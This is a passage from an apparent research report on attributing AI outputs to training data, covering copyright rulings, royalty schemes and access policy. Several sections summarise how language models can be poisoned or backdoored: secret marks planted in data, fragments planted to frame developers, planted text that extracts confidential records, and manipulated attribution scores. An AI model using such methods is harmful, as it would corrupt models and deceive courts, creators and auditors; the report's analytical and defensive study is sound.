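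Courts have so far relied on simpler comparisons. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a US judge had the training data and could compare it with the protected text. Ross, a legal research start-up, had trained its search tool on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, and the federal district court in Delaware found that the contractor had built them from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the judge compared 2,830 questions in the memos with the summaries and found that 2,243 summaries had been copied. A concession from Ross's own expert supported that finding. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that an appeals court later ruled against Ross too, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

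German judges have gone furthest in inferring from a model's output that it memorised a text. In November 2025 the regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine song lyrics, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the model had memorised them. The judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. OpenAI had objected that GEMA provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by setting up custom chatbots as experts on lyrics. It also argued that nobody can infer from an output that a model stores the text (LG München I, 2025). OpenAI has appealed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

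In July 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to music in a case against Suno, whose model generates songs. GEMA gave the model only the lyrics, title and style of six songs, and it produced their melodies. Conventus Law reports that the court considered one matching output per song sufficient and refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation for the matches. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the judges did hear a witness and listened to every track in evidence. Suno can appeal.

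GEMA had entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court held that repetition does not steer a model, because the prompt and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition makes a rare output more likely to appear at least once. If a model reproduced a melody once in 100 attempts on average, 176 attempts would have an 83% chance of producing a match. The match would still be good evidence that the model had learned the melody, since a long melody is very unlikely to appear by chance. An expert should report every attempt, because the number of failures shows how readily the model reproduces the melody.

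Neither Munich case tested whether a model's output alone can prove that it was trained on a work. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs, and OpenAI said that the nine lyrics had come from crawled web pages. The judges only had to decide whether the models had memorised works known to be in the training data. A case in which the developer denied having trained on the work would be harder to decide.

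A British court reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the model's parameters were not infringing copies because the model neither stores nor reproduces the training images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Getty's main claim about training was largely no longer at issue by then, because Getty could not show that the training took place in the UK. A claimant who proves that a developer trained on a work can therefore still lose without evidence of where the training happened.

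In the United States, two 2025 rulings, *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, treated training on books as fair use. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) points out that both judges stressed the lack of evidence that the models had produced infringing text. The Munich court rejected Suno's fair-use defence by distinguishing its case on this point. The many cases against OpenAI in New York were still at the summary-judgment stage in October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

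American litigants are also arguing about who can testify on memorisation. Mealey's reports that defendants in one case want to exclude a witness who asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works and repeated its answers (*Mosaic Copyright Defendants*, 2026). Mealey's also reports that in August, authors in a proposed class action defended an expert who had used a language model in a memorisation test (*Authors*, 2026). A language model's answer about another model is much weaker evidence than a recorded output that anyone can compare with the book.

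Legal scholars disagree about what such an output proves. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work easily. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these cases, though not recently. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), a study with funding from Google, argues that training is not reproduction as such because it encodes statistical patterns, but accepts that more empirical evidence would help. Stober and Dornis (2025), in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, argue that memorisation raises copyright problems even where an exception covers the training. All three positions make extraction tests more important to liability than influence scores, which could matter more for dividing payments.

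### Planting a mark before publication

If a model never repeats a work, the copyright owner needs another way to show that the developer trained on it. The obvious choice, membership inference, performs close to chance on large language models. Its false-positive rate is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe how the same model would have scored the work without training on it. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this lack of error control weakens tests of single items as legal evidence, and proposes a method that controls the error over a set of items.

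An owner who has not yet published a dataset can avoid the problem by planting a random secret. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. Before releasing the data, the owner chooses a secret prompt and a random response but includes neither in the dataset. Instead, the owner adds text designed so that training on it moves a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. If a developer's model later gives the secret response to the secret prompt, the owner has evidence that the developer used the data.

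Alice knows the design of Bob's model and his tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. She can't see his parameters, but she can see which tokens his model ranks as most likely at each position in the response. Some commercial services show the top 20.

The false-positive guarantee comes from the random choice of the response. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and Alice looks at the model's top $\ell$ predictions. If Bob never used her data, each secret token has a probability of $\ell/V$ of being among them. The probability of at least $t$ successes with $L$ secret tokens is then

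$$p\;=\;\sum_{j=t}^{L}\binom{L}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{L-j}$$

The model's vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the model's top 20 predictions. If Alice has 20 secret tokens and the model predicts just three of them, that would happen by chance about once in 13 million times.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and altered less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, using four secrets with five response tokens each, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about $10^{-55}$. For a standard membership test on 1,000 ordinary training samples, the corresponding probability was 0.025. The altered data did not noticeably lower the models' scores on common benchmarks.

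The guarantee depends on Alice choosing the secret at random and committing to it before the test. If she tried many secrets and reported the best, she would have to correct for the number of attempts. Even then, the guarantee rules out only coincidence. The test would still come out positive if Bob had received her data from someone who had permission to share it, or if Alice had placed the same text on other pages that he was allowed to use.

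Several practical limits make the method less useful than the tiny probability suggests:

- An owner can't protect data that they have already published.
- Crafting the text requires a similar model and a lot of computing time.
- The text worked across model sizes, but the researchers did not test it with a different tokenizer or after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.
- The added text is mostly gibberish, and an ordinary quality filter rejected all of it.

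Small owners would also struggle to supply enough altered data. The lowest share that worked was 0.001%, which would be 100 million tokens in a training set of 10 trillion, more than a single author could supply. Souly and colleagues found that for backdoors, the number of planted documents matters more than their share. The same may be true for Winter Soldier, but nobody has shown this.

### Who should be allowed to do it

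Winter Soldier is a poisoning attack with a harmless goal. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that others could use it to plant harmful behaviour, so a data owner's good intentions don't settle whether the technique should be widely available.

There is a reasonable case for letting owners mark their own data. The mark trains a model to give a meaningless response to a secret prompt, people without the prompt are unlikely to trigger it, and developers can avoid it by leaving the dataset out. The case is much weaker for marking data that belongs to others or that many people share, such as an online encyclopedia. Even developers who trained on that data lawfully would get a model with hidden behaviour, and they couldn't tell a harmless mark from a backdoor.

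A sensible rule would therefore limit marking to data the owner controls and to random responses with no useful meaning. The owner should deposit the secret with a neutral party before publication and record where the marked data appeared. These steps would protect developers from secrets chosen after the fact and give a court evidence it can check.

Many owners could use a simpler mark called a canary, which is a random string placed directly in the data. In these experiments, canaries were the most effective way to teach a model a secret. They work with the same probability test and can be made without gradients. A developer can counter them, though, by stopping the model from repeating strings in its training data. Winter Soldier works despite that defence, but a quality filter easily removes its text, so the present version adds little against a careful developer. An owner should have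 to show why a canary would not work before using the more dangerous technique.

### Fabricating evidence against a developer

A dishonest claimant could plant text in training data to make it look as if the developer had copied a protected work. *PoisonedParrot* (Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small fragments of a protected passage, spread over many ordinary-looking training samples, could make a model produce the passage. The attacker would then falsely accuse the developer of having trained on it.

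Researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on about 40,000 samples of 32 words each, taken from books published after the model's release. They left out the target passage and everything else from the same book. The planted samples made up 2% of the data. The researchers then gave the model the first quarter of the passage, generated 10,000 continuations and measured how close the best one came to the rest of the passage. It came about as close as the best continuation from a model trained on 30 to 40 exact copies of the passage.

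The attack also distorted the results of membership inference tests. For each of four tests, the researchers set the threshold just strict enough to classify the target passage as unseen, then counted how many real training samples the test identified. The tests identified 72% to 90% of them with a clean model, but only 2% to 9% after the strongest version of the attack, because they scored the target, which the model had never seen in full, as more like training data than nearly all the real samples.

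These results show that a close match and a positive membership test can both be misleading even when they agree, because the same planted text produced both. They do not establish that someone could frame the developer of a large commercial model, because the attacker supplied a large share of a small fine-tuning dataset, and the effect weakened when that share fell to 1%. The passages were also only 32 words long, and the experiments did not cover pretraining.

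### Telling copying from planting

An expert who suspects that someone planted data needs the exact training data, because the model's output may look the same whether or not anything was planted. PoisonedParrot suggests several comparisons.

| What to check | Suggests that the developer copied the work | Suggests that someone planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text in the training data | The whole work or long passages | Many unrelated documents with short, overlapping pieces |
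| Other passages from the work | The model also reproduces passages the expert chooses | The model reproduces only the claimant's passages |
| Source of the matching documents | A book collection or an established site | Recent pages, or pages with links to the claimant |
| Retraining without the suspicious documents | The output remains | The output disappears |

An index like OLMoTrace's would make the first check practical if the expert also looked for short matches. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues developed a defence called ParrotTrap, which flags samples that share many short word sequences with other samples. Against the stronger versions of the attack, it removed over 85% of the planted samples, along with up to 20% of the clean ones. It did less well against weaker versions, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attack might evade it. A court expert should get fewer false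 alarms because they have the disputed passage, which ParrotTrap lacks, and can search for pieces of it directly.

None of these checks is decisive alone. Reviews and fan sites also quote short pieces of famous books, but they tend to repeat the same well-known lines. Planted fragments would have to cover the whole passage. A model trained on a complete novel may still reproduce only its best-known pages, so the expert should choose comparison passages about as famous as the disputed one.

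Retraining gives the most direct answer but is realistic only for fine-tuning or small models. For larger models, attribution could help identify the documents responsible, since it has worked better on planted examples than on most other problems. But nobody has tested it against this attack, and the effect of each fragment may be too small to detect.

Proof that a third party supplied the text would not necessarily clear the developer. Ross got its copied material from a contractor, and the judge rejected its defence of innocent infringement. Proof of the text's source would matter much more if the claimant had planted it, because the claimant would then have created the evidence of copying.

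All of this depends on the developer having kept the training data and a record of where it came from. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) warns that developers can design their training process so that it leaves no stable evidence, and that even with a public summary of the data, the claimant still has to trace the source. Without the data and records, an honest developer accused on the basis of planted text could not show that the full work was never in the training data.

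## Test whether the scores survive people who profit from changing them

A dishonest copyright claimant might plant text to win one lawsuit, but paying creators by attribution score gives everyone who supplies data a reason to raise their scores before every payout. The model's developer may also benefit from changing the scores, because it may own some of the works or owe no royalties on others. When a high score brings blame, as in a poisoning investigation, people have a reason to lower it. The LDS doesn't test whether scores withstand this manipulation, because it uses data and models that nobody has manipulated. Publishing a scoring method lets outsiders check it, but also makes it easier for people to work out how to change their scores.

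### Schemes that already pay by attribution

The Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence for AI music services in 2025. Developers pay both for training and for the music their models generate. STIM divides the training money equally among the licensed works and intends to divide the rest according to which works influenced the output. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, it will divide that share according to how the service used the works in training. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested". At first it will collect monthly analyses from licensees, partly to evaluate the technology.

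STIM's *License for AI services* requires developers to use an approved attribution provider to report which works influenced the generated music and by how much. The preferred provider, Sureel, says on an undated page about AI art that it observes each artist's influence during training, analyses how the model processes each prompt and tunes the result to match human perception. An outsider couldn't recompute a score from that description. Tuning to perception may also make the scores diverge from the counterfactual effect, since a song can sound like the output without having influenced it.

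CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology". In June 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel, which it says will continue as a standalone platform. Warner, which has a large catalogue, will then own the firm that measures everyone's influence, though the purchase is not evidence that the scores are biased.

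Other music companies make similar promises. Beatoven.ai pays continuing royalties based on scores from Musical AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Beatoven.ai launches ‘fully licensed’ music AI model*. Musical AI says it can identify what percentage of an output came from each source. Sony's researchers have disclosed much more. Their paper, *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that makes a model forget a generated track and then checks which training tracks the model handles worse. Complete Music Update (2026) notes that such a method could support royalties, but that the paper demonstrates much less than a headline about it suggested. LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide avoid the problem by paying contributors according to their share of the dataset, according to Water & Music's *How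 music AI attribution actually works*.

ProRata's search engine, Gist, answers questions from licensed news articles. ProRata splits half of the revenue among publishers in proportion to how much of each answer rests on claims in their content, as an executive explains in Ellis (2025), *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution*. These payments depend on the content used in an answer, not on the data that shaped the model's parameters.

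People can exploit every one of these rules. Equal payment per work rewards anyone who registers many short works, and payment per claim rewards articles packed with claims. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that existing music royalties also rely on samples, proxies and thresholds. A payment rule can therefore be imperfect, as long as manipulating it costs more than it earns.

### What a data provider can do

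Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested how much a provider could gain by altering its own data. In their scheme, a developer collects data in rounds and most of the data stays the same from one round to the next. For each test item, the developer finds the $k$ training examples with the highest scores and pays a fixed amount for each. A provider's share of the money is therefore the share of these paid places that its examples $Z$ fill:

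$$\text{share}(Z)\;=\;\frac{1}{k\,|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|\{z\in Z:\ z \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } v\}\big|$$

where $V$ is the set of test items. The provider can't see the other training data, the test items, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. It may make only small changes to real examples, and it leaves their labels alone.

The researchers designed two attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the provider knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains its model. The provider trains 50 proxy models on similar data, then adjusts its examples to raise their scores on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the provider only needs to query the developer's current model. It alters each example until the model becomes less confident of the correct label.

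Lower confidence raises the score because an example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident of its label, which is also why planted examples escaped investigators. An image that the model recognises with 60% confidence can score 40 times as high as one it recognises with 99% confidence. Hard images tend to help the model if they are labelled correctly, but mislabelled ones tend to harm it and get negative scores.

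The provider calculates its changes on the current model but is paid for the next one. Wang and colleagues prove that this difference matters little in simple cases. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the provider changes one of $n$ examples, retraining shifts every score by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

In most of the image tests, the provider supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images. The table shows the provider's pay after the attack as a percentage of its pay for the unaltered images.

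| Test | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 456% | 644% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 417% | 596% |
| Smaller set of digits, simple network | 286% | 195% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, larger network | 217% | 185% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | Not tested | 263% |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks inflate pay "by" such percentages, but their tables give the new pay as a percentage of the old. A result of 185% therefore means an increase of 85%.

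Suppose a developer distributes $1,000,000 over 10,000 paid places, worth $100 each. A provider whose data would fill 100 places without manipulation is due $10,000. The Outlier Attack would raise that to between $18,500 and $64,400, and the Shadow Attack to between $21,700 and $45,600. The pool is fixed, so the extra money comes from the other providers. In the worst case, they lose $54,400 of their $990,000, or about 5.5%. Another provider due $10,000 would lose roughly $550, too little to make it suspect fraud.

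Part of the gain to 185% on CIFAR-10 may not come from careful design, because random noise of similar size also raised the provider's share, from 0.95% to 1.25%. The Shadow Attack on that dataset reached only 162% with 16,000 training images instead of 11,000. Other tests produced ratios above 2,000%, but from tiny starting shares. In one, the share rose from 0.02% to 0.62%, or from $200 to $6,200 in the example. The text attack replaced 15 characters in passages only 64 characters long, which a spelling check would catch. None of the tests used music, where a change too slight to hear might work as well as one too slight to see.

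### What a model owner can do

A developer that calculates the scores could invent them, but an auditor can detect this. A genuine influence score is calculated by multiplying a set of numbers for the test item by a set of numbers for the training example, so in a full table of scores, a limited number of rows determine the rest. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an auditor who can submit test items can check for this structure without seeing the training data.

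The developer can avoid that check by changing the model and then scoring it honestly. Many models are about equally accurate on the same data but depend on different examples. Yadav and colleagues search among them for one that gives a chosen training example a high score. They start near the original model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the chosen example's score and lower the scores of the examples ranked above it.

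In the tests, the developer trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. For each dataset, the developer picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each to first place. This succeeded for 64% of the images from CIFAR-10, 74% from a dataset of everyday objects and 88% from a dataset of pets, while keeping accuracy within three percentage points of the honestly trained model's. Just giving the chosen image extra weight in training never moved it to first place.

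An outsider who sees only the manipulated model may not notice a loss of three points, because they have no honest model to compare it with. Keeping the test items secret helps a little. When Yadav and colleagues recalculated the scores with test items that the developer had not used in the attack, fewer of the chosen images kept first place, though more stayed within a longer list of top images. A royalty scheme that pays for many works per output uses this kind of longer list.

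An even simpler manipulation is to double every parameter of a logistic regression model. This leaves each yes-or-no prediction unchanged but makes the model more confident, which changes the influence scores. Yadav and colleagues did this to a model whose scores another developer would use to reweight training data for fairness. The gap between groups in the final model's favourable predictions was up to 16% larger than without the attack. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the doubling, but comparing the model's probabilities with actual outcomes might.

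Yadav and colleagues prove that the attack cannot always work, because for some combinations of data no logistic regression model can put a given example near the top. The largest classifiers they attacked had about 206,000 parameters, and they leave large models to future work. The attack still matters for a royalty scheme, because a developer could use such an attack to favour works on which it owes no royalties.

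### What a participant in joint training can do

Hospitals and other organisations sometimes train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which averages them. The server can score each participant by how much its changes improve the model.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) let one of ten participants manipulate that score. The participant adds a small batch of artificial images to its own data, choosing classes that its real data lack. It adjusts the batch so that the resulting changes have a normal size and point in the direction the shared model is already moving.

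In each of nine combinations of image dataset and network, the attack raised the participant with the lowest honest score from tenth place to between second and seventh. In the CIFAR-10 test with the largest gain in rank, the participant's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the shared model's accuracy went from 76.8% to 77.6%. A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught the participant in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking a suspect at random, because the attack made the update look ordinary. Participants who already scored high gained little.

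Whether all of this counts as cheating depends on what the payment is for. In another CIFAR-10 test, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.2% under the attack, so the artificial images may have improved the model. A scheme that pays for improvement could reasonably reward that, but one meant to pay hospitals for collecting real records of rare conditions could not, so it would need to check where the data came from as well as how useful they were.

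### What each manipulator has to control

| Manipulator | What they change | What they need | What could expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Their own files | Queries to the current model, or similar data for proxy models | Comparison with a separately obtained original |
| Participant in joint training | The update they send | The shared model and a generator of realistic data | Inspection of their data, which joint training is meant to avoid |
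| Model owner | The training run | Control of training and of the model that gets scored | Repeating the training from complete records |

The provider has the weakest position, but there may be thousands of providers, and each can try again in every round. The model owner has far more power but leaves more evidence if someone requires it to keep records. A check that works against one may not work against the other, and some miss both. For example, recalculating a score from the developer's own model would confirm a score that a provider inflated, as well as one that the developer arranged through training.

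### Remedies that make manipulation less profitable

Removing duplicates prevents the simplest abuse, which is submitting the same work many times. Deng and Ma (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, proposed royalties based on attribution and, according to Wang and colleagues, briefly tried attacks such as copying data. Identical copies have identical gradients, so the influence formula gives them identical scores. If a song earns $10,000 from paid places for 100 outputs, ten copies of it could take up to 1,000 places and earn $100,000. A developer can find exact copies with little computing time, but a strict search for near-copies would also catch honest cover versions. Grouping near-copies and dividing one payment among their rights holders would be fairer. Neither removing nor grouping copies stops the attacks on images described above, because each altered image is different.

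A cap on pay per item limits the damage from a few extreme scores. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a digit image that was influential for no test images became influential for 105 after the Outlier Attack. In the $1,000,000 example, suppose the provider supplies 100 images, which earn an average of $100 each without manipulation and $644 each after the strongest attack. A cap of $300 per image would hold the total to $30,000, still three times what the provider is due. It would also underpay honest work that was unusually influential. And a provider could evade the cap by cutting a long recording into several items, so the scheme would need rules on what counts as one item.

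Even without manipulation, scores can change with the order of the training data, as Panda and colleagues showed. Averaging scores over several training runs makes pay less dependent on luck, but it would not remove a provider's manipulation, which can survive changes in the training run. The Shadow Attack, for example, is designed to raise the average score over 50 proxy models. Averaging could work better against a model owner, who has to find one particular set of parameters that favours the chosen example. Fresh runs by someone else would be unlikely to arrive at the same set. But those runs cost money, and they measure a work's influence on typical models, not on the one whose output customers bought.

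Averaging an example's effect over training runs can also hide a choice about what to reward. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. Both have the same average effect, but the second would matter more to a developer who trains many models and keeps the best.

A payment scheme could also stop rewarding high error. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised score divides each gradient by its length, which removes the direct benefit of making an example harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not test that score, and a provider might still change the gradient's direction, so a developer would need to test it against attacks before relying on it. They tested two other changes. Training on randomly cropped and shifted versions of the images reduced the manipulator's gains on digits with logistic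 regression but increased them on CIFAR-10, where the Shadow Attack's gain reached 821%. Paying only for outputs the model got right still left the manipulator with at least twice what it would have earned honestly.

### Independent recomputation

To check a model owner, someone independent has to confirm that honest training produced the model, by repeating the run or checking a record of it. Recalculating the scores on the same model is not enough. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of training, which would let a developer show that it followed the stated procedure without revealing the data. They also suggest testing whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. This test could expose a manipulated logistic regression, but it would also flag many honest developers, because honestly trained neural networks often stop short of a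 minimum.

Repeating the whole training run is unrealistic for a large model. Instead, a scheme could require the developer to keep full records and let an auditor repeat randomly chosen stretches of training from saved checkpoints. The developer would have to commit to those records before learning which stretches the auditor would pick. This proposal is untested, but it follows from Yadav and colleagues' observation that nobody can detect manipulated training without the logs or access to the process.

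The recalculation must also use the same scoring rule, because different families of methods disagree so much that a mismatch would prove nothing. Whoever does it should have no stake in the result. After Warner's purchase, STIM could ask a second firm to recalculate a random sample of Sureel's reports. Sureel would then have to disclose its method, at least to that firm.

### Whether to keep the scoring rule private

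The case for keeping the rule secret is that manipulators who can't target it directly will waste effort guessing and may get caught. A developer that notices abuse can also change a secret rule before providers adapt.

The experiments suggest that this protection is weak. The attackers in Wang and colleagues' tests did not know which scoring method the developer used. When the researchers scored the altered data with three methods on the smaller set of digits, the provider's pay rose to between 195% and 286% of its honest level. Hiding the model's parameters did not help much either. Attackers with full access to them raised pay to 662% on digits and 234% on CIFAR-10, while the Outlier Attack, without that access, reached 644% and 185%. Gao and colleagues add that participants can often find the type of rule in public documents or infer it from repeated results.

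Secrecy also harms honest providers. A songwriter whose payment falls from $10,000 to $4,000 needs to know whether listeners' requests changed, another provider inflated its scores, or the developer made a mistake. If the rule is secret, the songwriter can't make a specific complaint, and outsiders can't detect a developer that favours its own catalogue. The model owner has the most power to manipulate the scores, so it benefits most from secrecy.

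*Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes a rule that is much easier to contest. It pays creators when an AI system retrieves their work, in proportion to the number of bytes served and a weight for the type of request. Creators can inspect a log of every access to their work. To verify their share, they would still need an audited total for all other creators, and paying by the byte gives creators a reason to pad their work. The rule also doesn't pay for a work's influence on the system's parameters.

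For schemes that do measure influence, it is better to publish the scoring rule and keep secret only what a manipulator could use before a payout. That includes the sample of outputs to score, the random settings of the calculation and the thresholds that trigger a fraud check. The developer should deposit the sample and settings with a neutral party in advance, so that the developer can't choose them after seeing who would benefit. After the payout, each provider should get the scores for its own works and the right to have the neutral party recalculate them, which doesn't require giving the provider other people's files.

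Providers will learn from the published rule how to raise their scores, so a society should pay researchers to attack the rule before any money depends on it and again whenever it changes. If small changes to a file can still double a provider's income, the society should distribute most of the money by a cruder rule, such as the fallback STIM already has.

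## Set who may query the model, the data and the scores

A neutral party can recalculate a royalty score only if the developer gives it access to the model and the training data. Safety auditors and copyright claimants depend on the developer for access too. But access can also help people who want to misuse attribution, so a developer has to compare how much each kind of access would help them with how much it would help auditors, claimants and other legitimate users.

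### Levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can do | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Look for harmful answers and memorised text, and run weak membership tests | Check whether planted data had the intended effect |
| Known architecture | Train a good proxy, given the training data as well | Choose a better proxy for calculating edits |
| Final parameters | Calculate gradients, and test whether a dataset they hold was used | Download a near-perfect proxy for any model that others fine-tune from it |
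| Checkpoints and training records | Use the most accurate attribution methods, given the data as well | Calculate more accurate edits, mainly if someone will repeat the training |
| Full training data | Search it, score every example and retrain without suspicious ones | Find private or hazardous text, and learn which examples to imitate |

A developer can grant access to the model, the data and the scores separately. For example, it may publish a model's parameters and keep the data secret, or show an auditor the data but not the parameters.

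*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă et al., 2026) shows that access to a text classifier's parameters can help an auditor even without the developer's data. The auditor takes a copy of a dataset that the developer may have used, trains a reference model on that dataset alone, and compares how strongly the reference model and the developer's model associate particular keywords with particular classes. A close match suggests that the developer used the dataset. In tests on three groups of datasets, this worked better on average than membership tests that only query the model, especially when the datasets had distinctive quirks. The method relies on a fixed set of classes, so it would not carry over directly to a chat model.

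### How well a proxy replaces the real model

An auditor who can't access a model's parameters can train a proxy model instead. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* measures how much this reduces accuracy. The main target was ResNet-9, a small image network trained to tell cats from dogs. The researchers trained several proxies on the same 5,000 photographs, calculated TRAK scores on each and measured the LDS of those scores against ResNet-9 itself.

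| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS after imitating the target's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and size | 100% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Same design, smaller | 25% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A proxy with a similar design kept about two-thirds of the accuracy at 1.5% of the size, while the much larger ResNet-18 kept less than a third. For the last column, the researchers trained each proxy to imitate the target's output probabilities. This made the outputs more alike but changed the LDS by less than 0.03 in every case. Two models can give the same answers and still have very different gradients, so public queries add almost nothing to this kind of attribution.

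The researchers' own results suggest that they are too optimistic in concluding that an outsider who knows the general architecture can guess the remaining details. ResNet-18 is in the same broad family as ResNet-9, yet it was a worse proxy than a plain convolutional network. For a six-layer music model, a nine-layer proxy of the same type scored only 0.29, compared with 0.46 for a six-layer proxy and 0.45 for a three-layer one. A mismatch in size mattered less for text models. With GPT-2 as the target, a matching proxy scored 0.17, one with two-thirds as many parameters scored 0.16, and one with 3% as many scored 0.10.

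These figures measure how models of the target's type respond to their data. The researchers point out that LDS can't show whether a proxy explains one particular trained model, which is what someone investigating a deployed system usually wants to know.

### Whether secrecy hurts auditors more than attackers

Every proxy in that study was trained on exactly the same data as the target. The researchers assume that an outside auditor has this data, partly because new laws are making developers more open about it. But the laws they cite call only for summaries or notices about data sources, which aren't enough to train a proxy. An auditor without the data also has no examples to score.

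An attacker is in a better position than an auditor because they write the data they plant. They can also choose a victim who is fine-tuning an open model. In one of the study's tests, scores from the public version of GPT-2 predicted the effects of fine-tuning data slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model did (LDS of 0.18 versus 0.16). An attacker may therefore not need access to the fine-tuned model, which suggests that closing a model hinders auditors more than attackers.

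Secrecy hinders some attackers, though. Someone who guesses the wrong architecture may get scores as poor as those from ResNet-18. Even when attackers know the architecture, edits calculated on one network may have little effect on another, as Infusion found with image networks. Hiding the architecture probably protects language models less, since nearly all large ones are transformers, but the music results suggest details such as the number of layers can still matter.

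A proxy worked much better in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026). The attacker wants a language model to reveal someone else's confidential records. They know the format of the records but not the contents, and can only add text to the training data and query the finished model. The attacker used a proxy to calculate what text to plant, and recovered up to 86% of the secrets. The proxy had the same architecture as the target, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work if the target's architecture were unknown.

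Attackers also have methods that need no proxy. For example, Muhamed and colleagues' learned scorer worked through a commercial fine-tuning service. Keeping a model's design and parameters secret therefore partly protects against attacks calculated on a proxy but does little to stop the others. Secrecy hampers outside auditors far more than attackers, mainly because developers who close a model usually withhold the data too.

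The best response is to give auditors the training data, which matters more to them than public parameters. The makers of many open models publish only the parameters, which gives attackers an excellent proxy model but leaves auditors with no training examples to score.

### What the answers reveal

Training data can include medical records and private messages, so attribution can harm people who have no part in the dispute. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested tools that explain a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. An outsider who already has someone's record can submit it as a query. A training example often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same example, so the tool may return the record. If it does, the outsider knows for certain that the record was in the training data.

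The researchers trained simple classifiers on about 2,000 examples each and calculated influence by retraining them. The table gives the share of training examples that a tool would reveal this way.

| Training data | One example shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish photographs | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Income records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

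Unusual examples were often more exposed. When the tool showed five examples, it revealed every child under ten in the hospital data, though a training set contained only about four. It also revealed 84% of the few bird photographs. But rare examples were not always exposed. The tool revealed only 1% of the people under 20 in the income data, because youth predicted a low income so reliably that no single young person's record mattered much.

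Someone can learn far more by choosing queries that steer the tool away from examples it has already shown. Shokri and colleagues recovered almost the entire training set this way when each record had many features. As training sets grew, the share of examples exposed fell only slowly, and the number exposed rose. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of such research, calls showing influential training examples a direct breach of privacy.

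Scores can reveal information about the training data even when the service withholds the examples. If a service can score only documents in the training data, any score it returns confirms that the document is there. The scores can also show which people are easiest to expose. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses influence-based formulas to find the training examples most vulnerable to membership inference. These formulas could help a developer decide which records need protection or help an attacker choose targets.

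Scores can also expose the confidential data of the person asking. Suppose a hospital ranks public images by their average influence on its confidential ones, then publishes the scores. An outsider wants to know whether the hospital's set includes images of patients A and B. A's image alone would give two public images scores of 6 and 2, and B's alone would give them 2 and 4. If the published scores are 6 and 2, only A is in the set. If they are 4 and 3, the averages, both patients are.

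With more patients, the outsider solves a larger set of equations. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues tested this on 1,000 private photographs in *Curation Leaks* (2026). Their attack used TRAK scores and found every private photograph at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging over larger private sets gave much better protection. An auditor who uses victims' records as queries should therefore keep the resulting scores confidential too.

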